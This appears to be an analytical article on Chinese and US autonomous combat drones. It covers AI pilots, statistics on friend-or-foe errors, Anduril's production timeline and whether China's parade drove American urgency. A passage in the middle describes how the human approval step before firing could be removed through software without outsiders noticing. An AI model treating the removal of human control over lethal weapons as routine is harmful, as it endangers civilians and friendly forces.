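The most direct claim that China wants more autonomy comes from two unnamed American officials. They told The New York Times that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own, and that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks "without human input". The Times did not describe a test or say what intelligence the officials had seen.

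Even if the claim is true, it does not specify which decisions the drones would make. They might divide up targets that a commander had already chosen, as in the example of the two radars, or they might also choose the targets. The officials were more explicit about Russia, saying that its Lancet drones could "autonomously pick targets". Their remark about AI making battlefield decisions suggests they meant that China's drones could choose targets too, but they did not say so directly.

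They also did not connect the claim to the parade. Dozens of cheap drones attacking together would be a rather different weapon from a fighter-sized stealth jet. The claim more likely refers to small drones of the kind that could fly from a 16-ton mother ship, which China's state aircraft maker unveiled at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow and which the Times describes elsewhere in the article. *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat, also concerns PLA-linked research into lethal swarms for urban combat, particularly in Taiwan, according to CSET's summary.

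Procurement documents offer a way to check such claims without relying on anonymous officials. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work between January 2023 and December 2024. The CSET team found these requests with keyword searches and a large language model, and used a model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

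One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances greater than 200 miles. At 15 seconds per decision, a single controller would need 20 minutes to make one decision for each of 80 drones. A system of that size needs either a large team of controllers or software that makes most of the routine decisions. Another request was for a system that would take feedback on how humans or software agents scheduled and controlled simulations, and that would support deep reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error.

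Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests about targeting concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the first three steps in American doctrine. The later steps are choosing a weapon and the timing, engaging, and assessing the result. A few requests concerned assessing damage. The requests included software to recognise targets in satellite radar images, see through camouflage and help missiles distinguish a target from its background. These tools could help a person choose a target or help a drone attack on its own, and the requests do not show which use the PLA intends.

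The study also has important limits here. The researchers saw only unclassified requests and found none for a major weapon system. Many of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers also set aside most of the requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. The study therefore can't settle how autonomous China's combat drones are, and readers can conclude very little from its omission of the parade aircraft.

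*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article that draws on the same research programme, goes further. It describes PLA work on drone swarms that could find enemy forces, follow them and attack them together, and argues that the military "is delivering" on its plans. The first claim is plausible and agrees with what the officials told the Times. The second needs more support, because a request for bids shows what a buyer wants, not that anyone supplied a working product. Outsiders also can't easily check the documents, which are no longer online, because the CSET team withheld references to them.

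CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of public PLA contracts from April to November 2020, found that about 1.9 per cent involved AI or autonomy, and that target recognition for autonomous vehicles was among the main interests. It also reported that some PLA officers had serious reservations about developing lethal autonomous weapons, though they may since have changed their minds or lost the argument.

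### AI pilots in simulators and in the air

China has also tried to build software that can fly a fighter in combat. One common method is reinforcement learning. The program flies a very large number of simulated fights and receives a reward r after each step, for instance for getting behind the opponent, and a penalty for crashing. It gradually adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible:

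G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The number γ is slightly below 1, so a reward now counts a little more than the same reward later. Nobody has to program the manoeuvres, but the software learns only what the simulator contains and the reward measures.

In the best-known early demonstration, held in the United States in 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. In 2022 researchers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre in Sichuan reported their own simulated fight between a drone and a jet fighter, according to the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post. They said their system's faster learning could help a drone recognise "cheating manoeuvres" by human pilots, and that the method could extend to battles with several AI aircraft, which were still only a proposal at that point.

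The centre then tested its AI in real flight. In 2023, a team led by Huang Juntao reported in the Chinese journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* that an AI pilot had beaten a human in a real close-range dogfight. Futurism reported that the fight lasted 90 seconds. The team did not give the flight's date, but it must have taken place before they submitted their paper in October 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*.

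The EurAsian Times' *Drones Dogfight, As China’s AI-Controlled UAV Outsmarts, Outflanks Human-Operated UAV* reports that both aircraft were drones and the human flew one of them remotely, so the word "pilot" in the headlines is a little misleading. A remote pilot can't feel the aircraft turn and reacts to a picture that arrives slightly late. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* quotes the researchers as writing that autonomous aircraft could "completely outperform humans in terms of reaction speed". That may well be true, but this test was unusually favourable to the AI.

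The American programme flew its AI later, in a much larger aircraft. Fortune (2024) reported that an AI flew its first real dogfight in September 2023, in a modified F-16 called Vista, and that there had been about two dozen similar flights by May 2024. Some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. The same article found no indication that China could test its AI outside a simulator, which seems to conflict with Huang's experiment unless the claim applied only to full-size fighters. Bill Gray, Vista's chief test pilot, described AI that had not yet flown as "all guesswork".

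Later in 2024 Chinese scientists announced progress on another obstacle, the difficulty of explaining an AI's decisions, which the South China Morning Post said had baffled militaries for years. Software trained by reinforcement learning is often a black box, meaning that engineers can see which manoeuvre it chose but not why. Explaining the choice would help them find mistakes before a flight, but software whose choices can be explained could still attack the wrong aircraft.

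More recent Chinese work that has become public is again mainly simulated. *Chinese pilots defeated by AI in high-intensity, unpredictable air combat simulations* (Mishra, April 2025) described a system that bases its predictions on the physical mechanics of the aircraft. Its developers reported that it could defeat human pilots in simulated dogfights. This is a sensible way to predict where an opponent can go, because an aircraft must obey the laws of motion however strange its pilot's tactics, but it does little to establish who the opponent is.

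By August 2026, the PLA Air Force had linked real J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters with virtual fighters that pilots fly from the ground in the same training battle. In *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* (Liang, 2026), the commentator Zhang Junshe said that recordings of this training could provide data for AI pilots and help move them from following fixed rules to learning from data. Zhang also said that AI aircraft could be introduced into the training, but the article does not report that an AI had yet joined one of these battles or controlled a drone from the parade.

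### Why winning a duel is not enough

A handful of victories says little about reliability, even under the same conditions. If a system has won n fights out of n, the highest loss rate that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The five American wins in 2020 show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system's loss rate is below about 45 per cent. For a single win, such as the Chinese duel, the limit is 95 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that a system loses less than one fight in a hundred would take 299 straight wins. A simulator can easily run that many fights, but the result applies to war only as far as the simulator resembles war.

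A simulator can give the software the opponent's exact position, while a real drone has to estimate it from sensors that disagree, drop out or pick up false signals. A review of drone swarms by Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) lists electromagnetic interference, conflicting data from different kinds of sensors, and changes in weather and terrain as overlapping problems that make swarms less robust. Its abstract is largely about peaceful jobs such as mapping and deliveries. In a war, an enemy also creates interference on purpose.

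Deception is worse than noise because an enemy can study how the software behaves. If an AI pilot has learned to chase the aircraft with the largest radar echo, an enemy who notices this can repeatedly draw it away from the real attack with a cheap decoy carrying a reflector. Human pilots fall for tricks too, but a squadron of them won't all make exactly the same mistake, as drones with the same software might.

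The software may also face situations its designers never considered, such as a damaged airliner descending steeply towards a warship or a friendly fighter flying home with a broken radio. It was not trained on such cases, but may still choose an answer with high confidence. Gathering better examples is especially difficult for the PLA. *China's AI Arsenal* notes that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs, such as recordings of signals from foreign radars and weapons.

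Perhaps the biggest difference between a duel and a battle is that in a battle the software must tell friend from foe. In a duel, the only other aircraft is the enemy. Suppose a drone is flying among 200 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile and the rest are friendly or civilian. Its software correctly recognises 99 per cent of the hostile aircraft and wrongly labels only 1 per cent of the others as hostile. On average, it will mark 9.9 hostile aircraft and 1.9 friendly or civilian ones as targets. Roughly one in six of its targets will be a mistake, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of aircraft correctly.

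The training reward doesn't fix this by itself. If the program scores points for shooting down the other aircraft and the simulator never contains an airliner, nothing in training teaches it to hold fire. Designers can add airliners and penalties, but they have to think of each case and decide how heavily to penalize an error compared with letting an enemy escape.

Some simpler uncrewed weapons have already performed poorly in war. Russia tested an armed uncrewed ground vehicle in Syria in 2018, and it lost its signal and missed targets, The New York Times reports. The main problem seems to have been remote control rather than full autonomy, so the case doesn't show how well AI pilots would work. But it does show that combat can quickly expose problems that don't appear in a maker's demonstrations.

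### A change that outsiders might not see

Although reliable autonomy is difficult to build, removing human approval could be fairly easy. A drone with a human in the loop might already find an aircraft, identify it as hostile, work out a firing position and prepare a missile, then wait for an operator's approval before firing. A programmer could remove that last requirement, let the drone treat silence as approval once the data link has failed, or let it accept an approval given before take-off for a whole area and a fixed period. These changes would not require a new wing, sensor or antenna.

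Modern drones are well suited to such changes. The American YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' mission software in flight, and according to Liang, Feihong advertises that engineers can quickly add new algorithms to Hongshan. The EurAsian Times reported that the decision-making program in Huang's duel was not tied to a particular airframe and suggested that it could run on almost any Chinese fighter. That is optimistic, because each aircraft turns and accelerates differently, so engineers would have to adapt and test the program. Russia's Lancet is a partial precedent. People piloted the drone at first, and later versions gained autonomous targeting, although its makers may have changed some hardware as well.

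Photographs would not show whether a drone needs human approval to fire, because the aircraft would look the same either way. Watching an exercise might not help, since a missile launched with approval looks like one launched without it. Foreign intelligence services could listen for radio messages to the drone, but encryption would hide their meaning, and the drone might have received approval long before it fired. Even an attack under heavy jamming would be uncertain evidence, because the drone could have been following orders to hit a fixed target that a person had chosen beforehand.

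Some limits are physical. If Type A does rely on other aircraft to find its targets, new software alone would not change that. A drone also needs enough onboard computing power to interpret its sensor data. Removing the human approval step would not make it better at identifying targets, and a sensible commander would worry that it might shoot down friendly aircraft. That worry would be much smaller where the PLA had no aircraft of its own. There the PLA might accept a drone that identifies targets fairly crudely, particularly if jamming would stop a drone that needs permission from firing at all.

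## Did the parade cause the alarm in Washington?

The claim that the parade alarmed Washington comes mainly from one New York Times article, published on 12 April 2026. In it, Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano reported that the drones in Beijing had caused alarm in the United States, where defence and intelligence officials concluded that the American programme lagged behind China's. The reporters attributed this conclusion to three unnamed officials. They also reported that the Pentagon had pressed American companies to move faster, and that Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A wingman drone, had started production at its new Ohio factory three months early.

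The account contains three separate claims: that officials were alarmed, that they judged the American programme to be behind, and that the parade led American companies to build drones sooner. Any of these could be true without the others. Officials could be alarmed by a rival they judged to be behind, and the factory that opened ahead of time could have done so for reasons unrelated to the parade.

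Later accounts have stated the link more strongly. *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, an article on the Turkish news site Harici, described Anduril's drones as "a direct response" to those in the parade and dated the start of production to February 2026, a month too early. The drones can't be a response to the parade, because Anduril began designing them in 2024.

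### Were American officials alarmed?

Officials who spoke on the record in September 2025 mostly sounded calm, and they had little to say about the drones.

On 2 September, before the parade, General Kevin Schneider, the commander of US air forces in the Pacific, said that "we are not deterred", FlightGlobal reported. He was therefore predicting his reaction to the parade. Schneider and other Air Force leaders had already discussed the event and agreed that it was mostly about "messaging", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They had a fair idea of what it would show. On the same day, TWZ's *Top USAF General In Pacific “Not Deterred” By Drones, Missiles To Be Showcased At Huge Chinese Parade* (2025) reproduced an analyst's post about Type B, which was still under its cover.

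President Donald Trump called the ceremony "very, very impressive" on 3 September, according to PBS's *Trump says China and Russia 'were hoping I was watching'* (2025). In an interview quoted in News Arena's *Trump directs Pentagon to boost deterrence against Russia, China* (2025), Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth blamed the previous administration's weakness for driving Russia and China together, and said Trump had told the department to rebuild the military. On 9 September Hegseth held his first call with China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun. Hegseth's spokesman described it as "candid and constructive", Fox News reported.

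The nearest thing to public alarm came on 22 September, less than three weeks after the parade. At a large defence conference in Maryland, senior Air Force and Space Force intelligence officials warned that China was developing and deploying new fighters and satellites at an alarming pace, according to The Washington Times (2025). The warning shows concern about Chinese aircraft, but it was about fighters and satellites, not wingman drones.

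China also got less attention at this conference than in earlier years. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, used to repeat "China, China, China" there to argue for more money and attention. Defense One's *China, China, Chi—wait, what?* (2025) describes an Air Force adjusting to an administration more interested in defending the American homeland. Air Force leaders who wanted to keep the focus on China had good reason to bring up the parade.

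Officials' public calm is still weak evidence of what they thought in private. A general whose job is to deter China would be unlikely to say publicly that a parade had alarmed him. American commanders have also played down Chinese aircraft before. In 2023 General Ken Wilsbach said he did not think the J-20 was a "dominating aircraft" compared with American stealth fighters.

Trade press coverage of the parade could have given officials in Washington a reason to worry. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to Chinese state media, the more advanced drones would be able to strike targets without human guidance. The magazine did not name the outlet or the drones, and the claim goes well beyond the "autonomous coordination" described in the official commentary. But readers might easily have taken it as a description of the drones that had just crossed Tiananmen Square.

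It is therefore quite plausible that some officials were alarmed, but three people are too few to show how widespread the alarm was. They also spoke to the Times for an article published seven months later, and by then they may have remembered the parade as more of a turning point than it seemed in September.

### Did they judge the United States to be behind?

The judgement that the American programme lagged depends entirely on the Times' three anonymous sources. Anonymity is normal for people who discuss intelligence, but readers can't tell whether all three had seen the same assessment, how senior they were, or what they were comparing. A country might lead in one area, such as the number of designs, flight testing, aircraft delivered to units or software, and lag in the others.

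The parade alone could support only a narrow version of the claim. China displayed four unfamiliar jets on trucks, and nobody outside the country could confirm that any of them had flown. One week earlier, General Atomics had flown its YFQ-42A, the first of the US Air Force's two new wingman prototypes. So on 3 September, China had more new designs on show, but the United States was ahead in confirmed flights of its newest wingmen.

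American intelligence agencies may have known much more, for example from satellite observation of the Chinese drones in testing. That would be a far better basis for the judgement, but it would mean that the parade prompted their conclusion while the evidence came largely from elsewhere. Dahm, the Mitchell Institute analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the PLA was showing "exactly what they want us to see". Professional analysts would presumably allow for that.

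The Pentagon had a chance to set out its view in its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025. FlightGlobal found that the report gave general updates on Chinese aircraft and few specifics. The Pentagon wrote that China had begun testing the J-36 and J-50 fighters in December 2024, and that they could become operational by 2035. It expected such fighters to guide uncrewed aircraft in combat. It also judged the WZ-9 Divine Eagle, a large Chinese drone, to be "semi-operational" after a deployment to the South China Sea.

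FlightGlobal's summary mentions wingman drones only in connection with the November 2024 Zhuhai airshow, where China displayed its ambition to use AI to control several kinds of drone, including some that would accompany piloted jets such as the two-seat J-20. It does not mention the parade aircraft or any judgement that the American programme was behind.

This omission shouldn't carry much weight. The developments FlightGlobal gives dates for all happened in 2024, so the Pentagon may have finished most of its research before the parade. An annual report on China's forces also wouldn't usually compare them with American programmes. The report does show that the Pentagon already thought Chinese wingmen worth describing on the basis of an airshow held ten months before the parade.

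American officials also still said they were ahead. When the YFQ-44A first flew, Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said that the flights would help deliver drones at a pace and scale "that keeps us ahead of the threat". Meink was promoting his own programme, so his statement is no better evidence than an anonymous remark that the programme lagged. Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano themselves thought it difficult to say which country held the overall lead, according to Harici.

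### The American timetable

The US Air Force was briefing reporters on wingman drones in 2022, and by 2023 it had a notional plan for 1,000 of them. Early in 2024 it gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to design and test production-ready aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Flies for the First Time* (2025). Anduril said its aircraft first flew 556 days after design work began. That flight was on 31 October 2025, so by the company's count the work began on 23 April 2024, more than sixteen months before the parade.

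Plans for Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory also predate the parade. The Associated Press' *Palmer Luckey’s defense company* reported Anduril's choice of Ohio on 16 January 2025. The Ohio Governor's Office's *Ohio Partners with Anduril to “Rebuild the Arsenal” for Essential National Security Needs* gave July 2026 as the target for making the first products.

The July 2026 date was already earlier than first planned. Keith Flynn, who is in charge of production at Anduril, told Cushman in *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production* that the company had originally planned to open the site in early 2027. Anduril moved the opening to mid-2026 because, Flynn said, "We wanted to move forward even faster". It must have made this change by January 2025, since the public announcement that month already included the new date. The project's largest known acceleration,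 roughly half a year, came at least seven months before the parade.

Before the parade, Anduril also hired the people who would start the production line. *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio* (Chomsky) reports that the first 25 Ohio employees joined in July 2025 and trained at the company's headquarters in California. That month, Hegseth sent senior Pentagon officials a memorandum called "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance". *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes the memorandum as the low-cost part of a strategy that combines huge numbers of disposable drones with fewer, more capable ones. The memorandum had little to do with wingmen, but it shows that the Pentagon was already in a hurry to buy drones eight weeks before the parade.

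The dates of the first flights also suggest that the parade did not spur the programme into action. SOFREP's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Makes First Flight, Kicks Collaborative Combat Aircraft Effort Into High Gear* confirms that the YFQ-42A flew on 27 August 2025, before the parade. The Aviationist noted that both prototypes had originally been due to begin flight testing by the end of the summer, and the YFQ-44A missed that date by more than a month. But Anduril vice president Diem Salmon said at the September conference that the company was "still well ahead of the program schedule", as TWZ's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown* recalled. If Salmon was right, Anduril had built up its lead before the parade could have had much effect.

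According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, the Air Force confirmed after the October flight that it still expected to decide on production in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026.

| Date | Event | Distance from the parade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Air Force generals brief reporters on wingman drones | About 3 years before |
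| April 2024 | Anduril begins designing the YFQ-44A | 16 months before |
| December 2024 | China begins testing the J-36 and J-50 fighters | 9 months before |
| 16 January 2025 | News of the Ohio factory, with production planned from July 2026 | 7½ months before |
| 10 July 2025 | Hegseth issues the drone memorandum | 8 weeks before |
| July 2025 | Anduril hires its first 25 Ohio workers | About 2 months before |
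| 27 August 2025 | The YFQ-42A makes its first flight | 1 week before |
| 3 September 2025 | China holds the parade | – |
| 31 October 2025 | The YFQ-44A makes its first flight | 8 weeks after |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon publishes its China report | About 3 months after |
| January 2026 | Anduril plans to start production in Ohio by the second quarter | About 4 months after |
| 23 March 2026 | Anduril announces that production in Ohio has begun | 6½ months after |

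### How early was the early start?

Anduril announced the start of production on 23 March 2026. Reporters had toured an almost empty building on 19 March, just before work began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Production started 100 days ahead of the July 2026 target, so the Times' figure of three months is right.

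But Anduril had already replaced the July target by then. On the day the YFQ-44A first flew, in October 2025, the company said production would begin in Ohio in the first half of 2026. In January 2026 it narrowed this to the second quarter, which began on 1 April. Anduril could have been as little as nine days ahead of its most recent public plan.

The change of target from "July" to "the first half" leaves the most room for the Times' version of events. Anduril made the change at some point between January and October 2025, and the parade took place eight weeks before the end of that period. Someone at the Pentagon could have called Anduril in mid-September and asked it to hurry. There is no public record of such a call, and the change may have been as small as one day, since a factory that opens on 30 June instead of 1 July meets the newer target.

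Anduril's executives gave other reasons for the speed. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, said in Axios' *Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"* (2026) that Anduril had to move before the government placed an order. He imagined winning contracts for weapons to deter China from invading Taiwan, and the war starting during the three years it took to deliver them. This motive concerns China but doesn't depend on the parade. Jason Levin, an engineering executive at Anduril, said in Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) that the factory would let the company make the drones in quantity.

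There are conflicting accounts of pressure from the Pentagon. John Malone, who runs production of the drone, said in Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) that the Air Force had "motivated and encouraged industry" to have large numbers ready within the decade. Luckey spoke of "a lot of this pressure from the department", although he was describing blunt demands that companies fix their faults. But four months later, when the factory finished its first aircraft, Malone said that nobody had ever adjusted his team's timelines and that he had felt no pressure to speed anything up, according to Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026).

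Malone's two statements are compatible if the Air Force encouraged companies to aim for high output by 2030 but never asked his team to change a particular date. He was also speaking at a party for the workers and their families, where a story about panic in Washington would have been out of place. Still, Malone is a named source who ran the line, and he denied what the Times' account implies. None of the Anduril executives quoted in these articles mentioned the parade.

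The practical effect of the early start was small in any case. Anduril's initial goal was about 50 aircraft a year, so at full pace 100 extra days would yield

50 × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ 14 aircraft.

The real number was much lower because a new production line starts slowly. Anduril did not finish its first Ohio aircraft until 27 July 2026. It had already been building the drones at a low rate in California, FlightGlobal reported, so the Ohio opening expanded existing production.

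### Money and other reasons for urgency

No one is known to have cited the parade as a reason for changing the wingman programme's budget. In a passage about the arms race, Harici mentioned a request for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems while retelling the Times article. That request was probably part of the fiscal year 2026 budget, which the Pentagon drew up before the parade.

On 21 April 2026, nine days after the Times article, the Pentagon asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion would go to one little-known office, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received the year before. The office works with American commandos to test and evaluate various systems, which is quite different from buying drone wingmen for fighters. The size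 of the request suggests urgency about drones, but the parade was only one possible reason for it, and not the most recent.

Drones that have destroyed targets in war are a stronger argument for spending than drones displayed in a parade. By spring 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and the war in Ukraine had provided four years of evidence about what drones could do. Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) attributed the American military's growing interest in uncrewed aircraft to battlefield successes in those two wars. Axios also wrote that the war in Iran had added urgency to the work in Ohio.

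### Trigger, confirmation or argument

The parade did not set the American programme in motion. The contracts, the factory, the first workers and the Air Force's deadline were all in place by August 2025. The parade may have shifted Anduril's schedule by some weeks, or prompted conversations that nobody has made public.

The parade more likely confirmed existing worries than caused them. Chinese companies had been exhibiting wingman designs at Zhuhai since 2021, and the J-36 and J-50 had shown that China could develop advanced aircraft quickly. In June 2025 a commercial satellite photographed covered drones at the parade training base, and American intelligence has better satellites than that. Analysts who follow China almost certainly knew before 3 September that it was building combat drones. They could still have learned something useful from the parade, because a government that shows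 four new designs to foreign leaders is probably serious about at least some of them. Harici reported that the Pentagon "finalized" its assessment by studying the parade, which fits this reading, though the report is a second-hand summary and may not reflect what the officials said.

The parade also gave officials a convenient way to argue for plans they had already made. Pictures of Chinese drones passing Xi, Putin and Kim are easier to show to Congress than a classified assessment. The three officials spoke to the Times in the weeks before a record budget request, when a report that the United States was falling behind would help anyone who wanted the money. The timing doesn't prove that they were lying, or even that they had the budget in mind.

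Anduril had reasons unrelated to the parade for starting production a few months before the Air Force's decision. It had put about $1 billion into the factory before it knew whether the Air Force would choose its drone, and it was competing with General Atomics and Northrop Grumman for the order. Speed was central to its sales pitch, and its chief operating officer, Matt Grimm, claimed that the company could cut a typical weapons programme from 12 years to two or three. It also had to satisfy Ohio, where the project's backers had planned to ask a state fund for $70 million and some people had doubted that the factory would ever be built.

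Intelligence officials probably saw the parade as confirmation of what they already believed, while people seeking money found it most useful as an argument for funding. Nobody has published a letter, a contract change or a named official's account, dated between September 2025 and March 2026, in which the Air Force asked Anduril to start sooner because of the Chinese drones. Such evidence would strengthen the Times' version.

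## Is the United States behind China in combat drones?

China is ahead in large stealth combat drones, at least among aircraft that either country has made public. The United States is probably ahead in wingman drones. It has ordered two types into production and shown a fighter pilot controlling one in flight. The numbers can't yet be compared because neither government has said how many of these drones it has built.

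The table gives the public position on 6 December 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of aircraft | Two wingmen in production, no known large stealth combat drone | GJ-11, its naval version and several other new jets | China |
| Aircraft ordered | Three production lots, sizes secret | Not publicly known | Unclear |
| Aircraft built | Production under way, total not publicly known | Not publicly known | Unclear |
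| Weapons tests | Two missile shots at simulated targets | One reported GJ-11 hit in training | Neither |
| Teaming flights | Fighter pilot has controlled a wingman | GJ-11 filmed beside fighters, controller not publicly known | United States |
| Mission autonomy software | Flown on both wingman types | Shown in swarms, not publicly tied to a parade drone | United States |
| Production capacity | Up to 150 a year, according to Anduril | Not publicly known | Unclear |
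| Units equipped | One experimental unit | GJ-11 officially in service | China |

### Orders, capacity and deliveries

On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force awarded contracts to finish developing and produce both of its prototype wingman drones. The production versions are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury (the prototypes have a Y in front, as in YFQ-42A). The awards came four months ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Northrop Grumman, which had paid for its own competing drone, got no order.

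The contracts cover three batches of aircraft. Colonel Helfrich would not tell reporters how many aircraft each batch contains or what they cost (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Air Force said it wanted more than 150 combat-ready wingmen by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Those are goals, and the firm order could be much smaller than either.

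Anduril's figure of 150 aircraft a year refers to its factory's capacity, and the company had no orders for that many. In June it said the line was "currently capable" of that rate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Three months earlier, it had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it hoped to raise the rate from 50 to 150 by hiring workers and adding shifts.

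The first aircraft built in Ohio took 126 days, according to AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*. The line has about 22 workstations. If each station held one aircraft and every aircraft took 126 days to pass through them all, the factory would finish

22 × 365 ÷ 126 ≈ 64 aircraft a year.

To reach 150, Anduril would have to cut the time to about 54 days. That is plausible, because the first aircraft on a new line is usually the slowest to build and the design is simple. Anduril says that 94 per cent of the components are commercially available, and the engine comes from a business jet. But only about 30 people were building the first batches in March. The figure of 150 is probably what the factory could produce with enough workers, parts and orders.

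Even less is publicly known about deliveries. General Atomics said in June that its manufacturing was well under way, and Anduril declined to say how many aircraft it had built before the Ohio line opened.

In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the service intended to have at least 500 wingman drones in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, called this an increase from the service's recent plans. If the Air Force had 150 at the end of 2030, it would need 350 more in the following two years, or 175 a year. Two factories could build that many if Anduril came close to its stated capacity.

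Paying for the drones is the harder part. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million in 2027 to start buying them. At its earlier estimate of about $30 million each, that would buy 33 at most, and 500 would cost about $15 billion. Officials say the real price is lower, but they have not published it. The plan for 500 therefore depends on several years of much larger budgets, which Congress has yet to approve.

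China has published no order, production or delivery figures for any of the parade drones. It may be building them faster than the United States is building its own, or hardly building them at all.

### Tests in the air

Both American wingmen have now fired a missile. In a test announced in July, the YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a standard American air-to-air missile, at a simulated target, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target".

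The YFQ-42A followed in late November, also firing an AIM-120 at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). It launched the missile from an internal bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, considers this an important difference between the two designs, because the Fury has no bay and carries its weapons under the wings. The YFQ-42A can therefore carry missiles to the front of a battle with a much smaller radar echo.

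Starting with a simulated target is sensible because it lets engineers check the release, the data link and the commands to the missile without risking another aircraft. But such a test does not show that the drone and missile can hit a target that turns, jams or releases decoys.

By that standard, two smaller military powers have shown more than either the United States or China. Australia's MQ-28 fired at a real target drone in December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). Turkey's Kizilelma has shot down an aerial target. The GJ-11's reported hit came from a strike mission, so it is not evidence of air combat.

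The American lead in teaming is clearer, though recent. Bailey (2026) reports in *USAF Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* that the YFQ-44A flew with piloted fighters in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, in what the Air Force called "a realistic operational environment". The exercise tested operations from small, scattered bases, which are harder for an enemy to destroy than one large airfield. An F-22 pilot first took control of a YFQ-44A in October 2026.

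China may have done the same with a J-20 and a GJ-11, but its film shows only that the aircraft flew together. The United States is therefore ahead on this measure in public evidence, though not necessarily in capability.

A larger test is due in December 2026. Both companies' drones have fired missiles in preparation for it, and the Air Force plans to validate the system at an event called Emerald Flag, according to DefenseScoop's *General Atomics*.

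### Who is writing the American software?

Reports of the June contracts differed on how many companies were competing to write the mission autonomy software. Novelly's summary gave the number as "six other companies", while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* gave it as "three other firms".

Both numbers are correct, but they refer to different groups. The Air Force chose six companies that may sell it software over the next six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It then gave three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, money to compete now. The word "other" is misleading in both reports because Anduril belongs to both groups and General Atomics is one of the six.

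The three funded companies have two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. Every supplier has to follow the same government-owned design standard so that the Air Force can move software from one type of drone to another.

This arrangement should protect the Air Force from depending on one company's software for decades. It also means the service has ordered aircraft before choosing the software that will fly their missions. If none of the three candidates is good enough by 2027, the factories may be building drones that can do little more than follow a fighter.

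The software has already caused problems. Novelly reported that Anduril's decision to make its prototype semi-autonomous from the start delayed the first flight by months. In April 2026 an error in the autopilot program caused a YFQ-42A to crash at General Atomics' airport in California, which stopped flight tests for a little over a month. The autopilot is part of the flight software, so the crash is poor evidence of how well the tactical programs work.

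Those have since made progress, including the formation flight using Shield AI's software that Stassis reported in November. China has also demonstrated swarm software, but no public flight has shown it controlling any of the jets from the parade. Outsiders can examine a record of American successes and failures but have almost nothing comparable for China.

### Units that have the drones

The United States has no combat squadron equipped with wingman drones, but an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada works out tactics for them and takes them to exercises. The unit began as a detachment in 2023 and later became the equivalent of a full squadron, according to Flying's *U.S. Air Force Launches Experimental Operations Unit*. The Air Force hopes to have the first wingmen fully operational by the end of the decade.

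The U.S. Air Force has also chosen Beale Air Force Base in California for a unit that would keep drones ready to deploy worldwide. The drones would rarely fly in peacetime, so the base would need far fewer maintainers than usual, Defense One (2025) reported.

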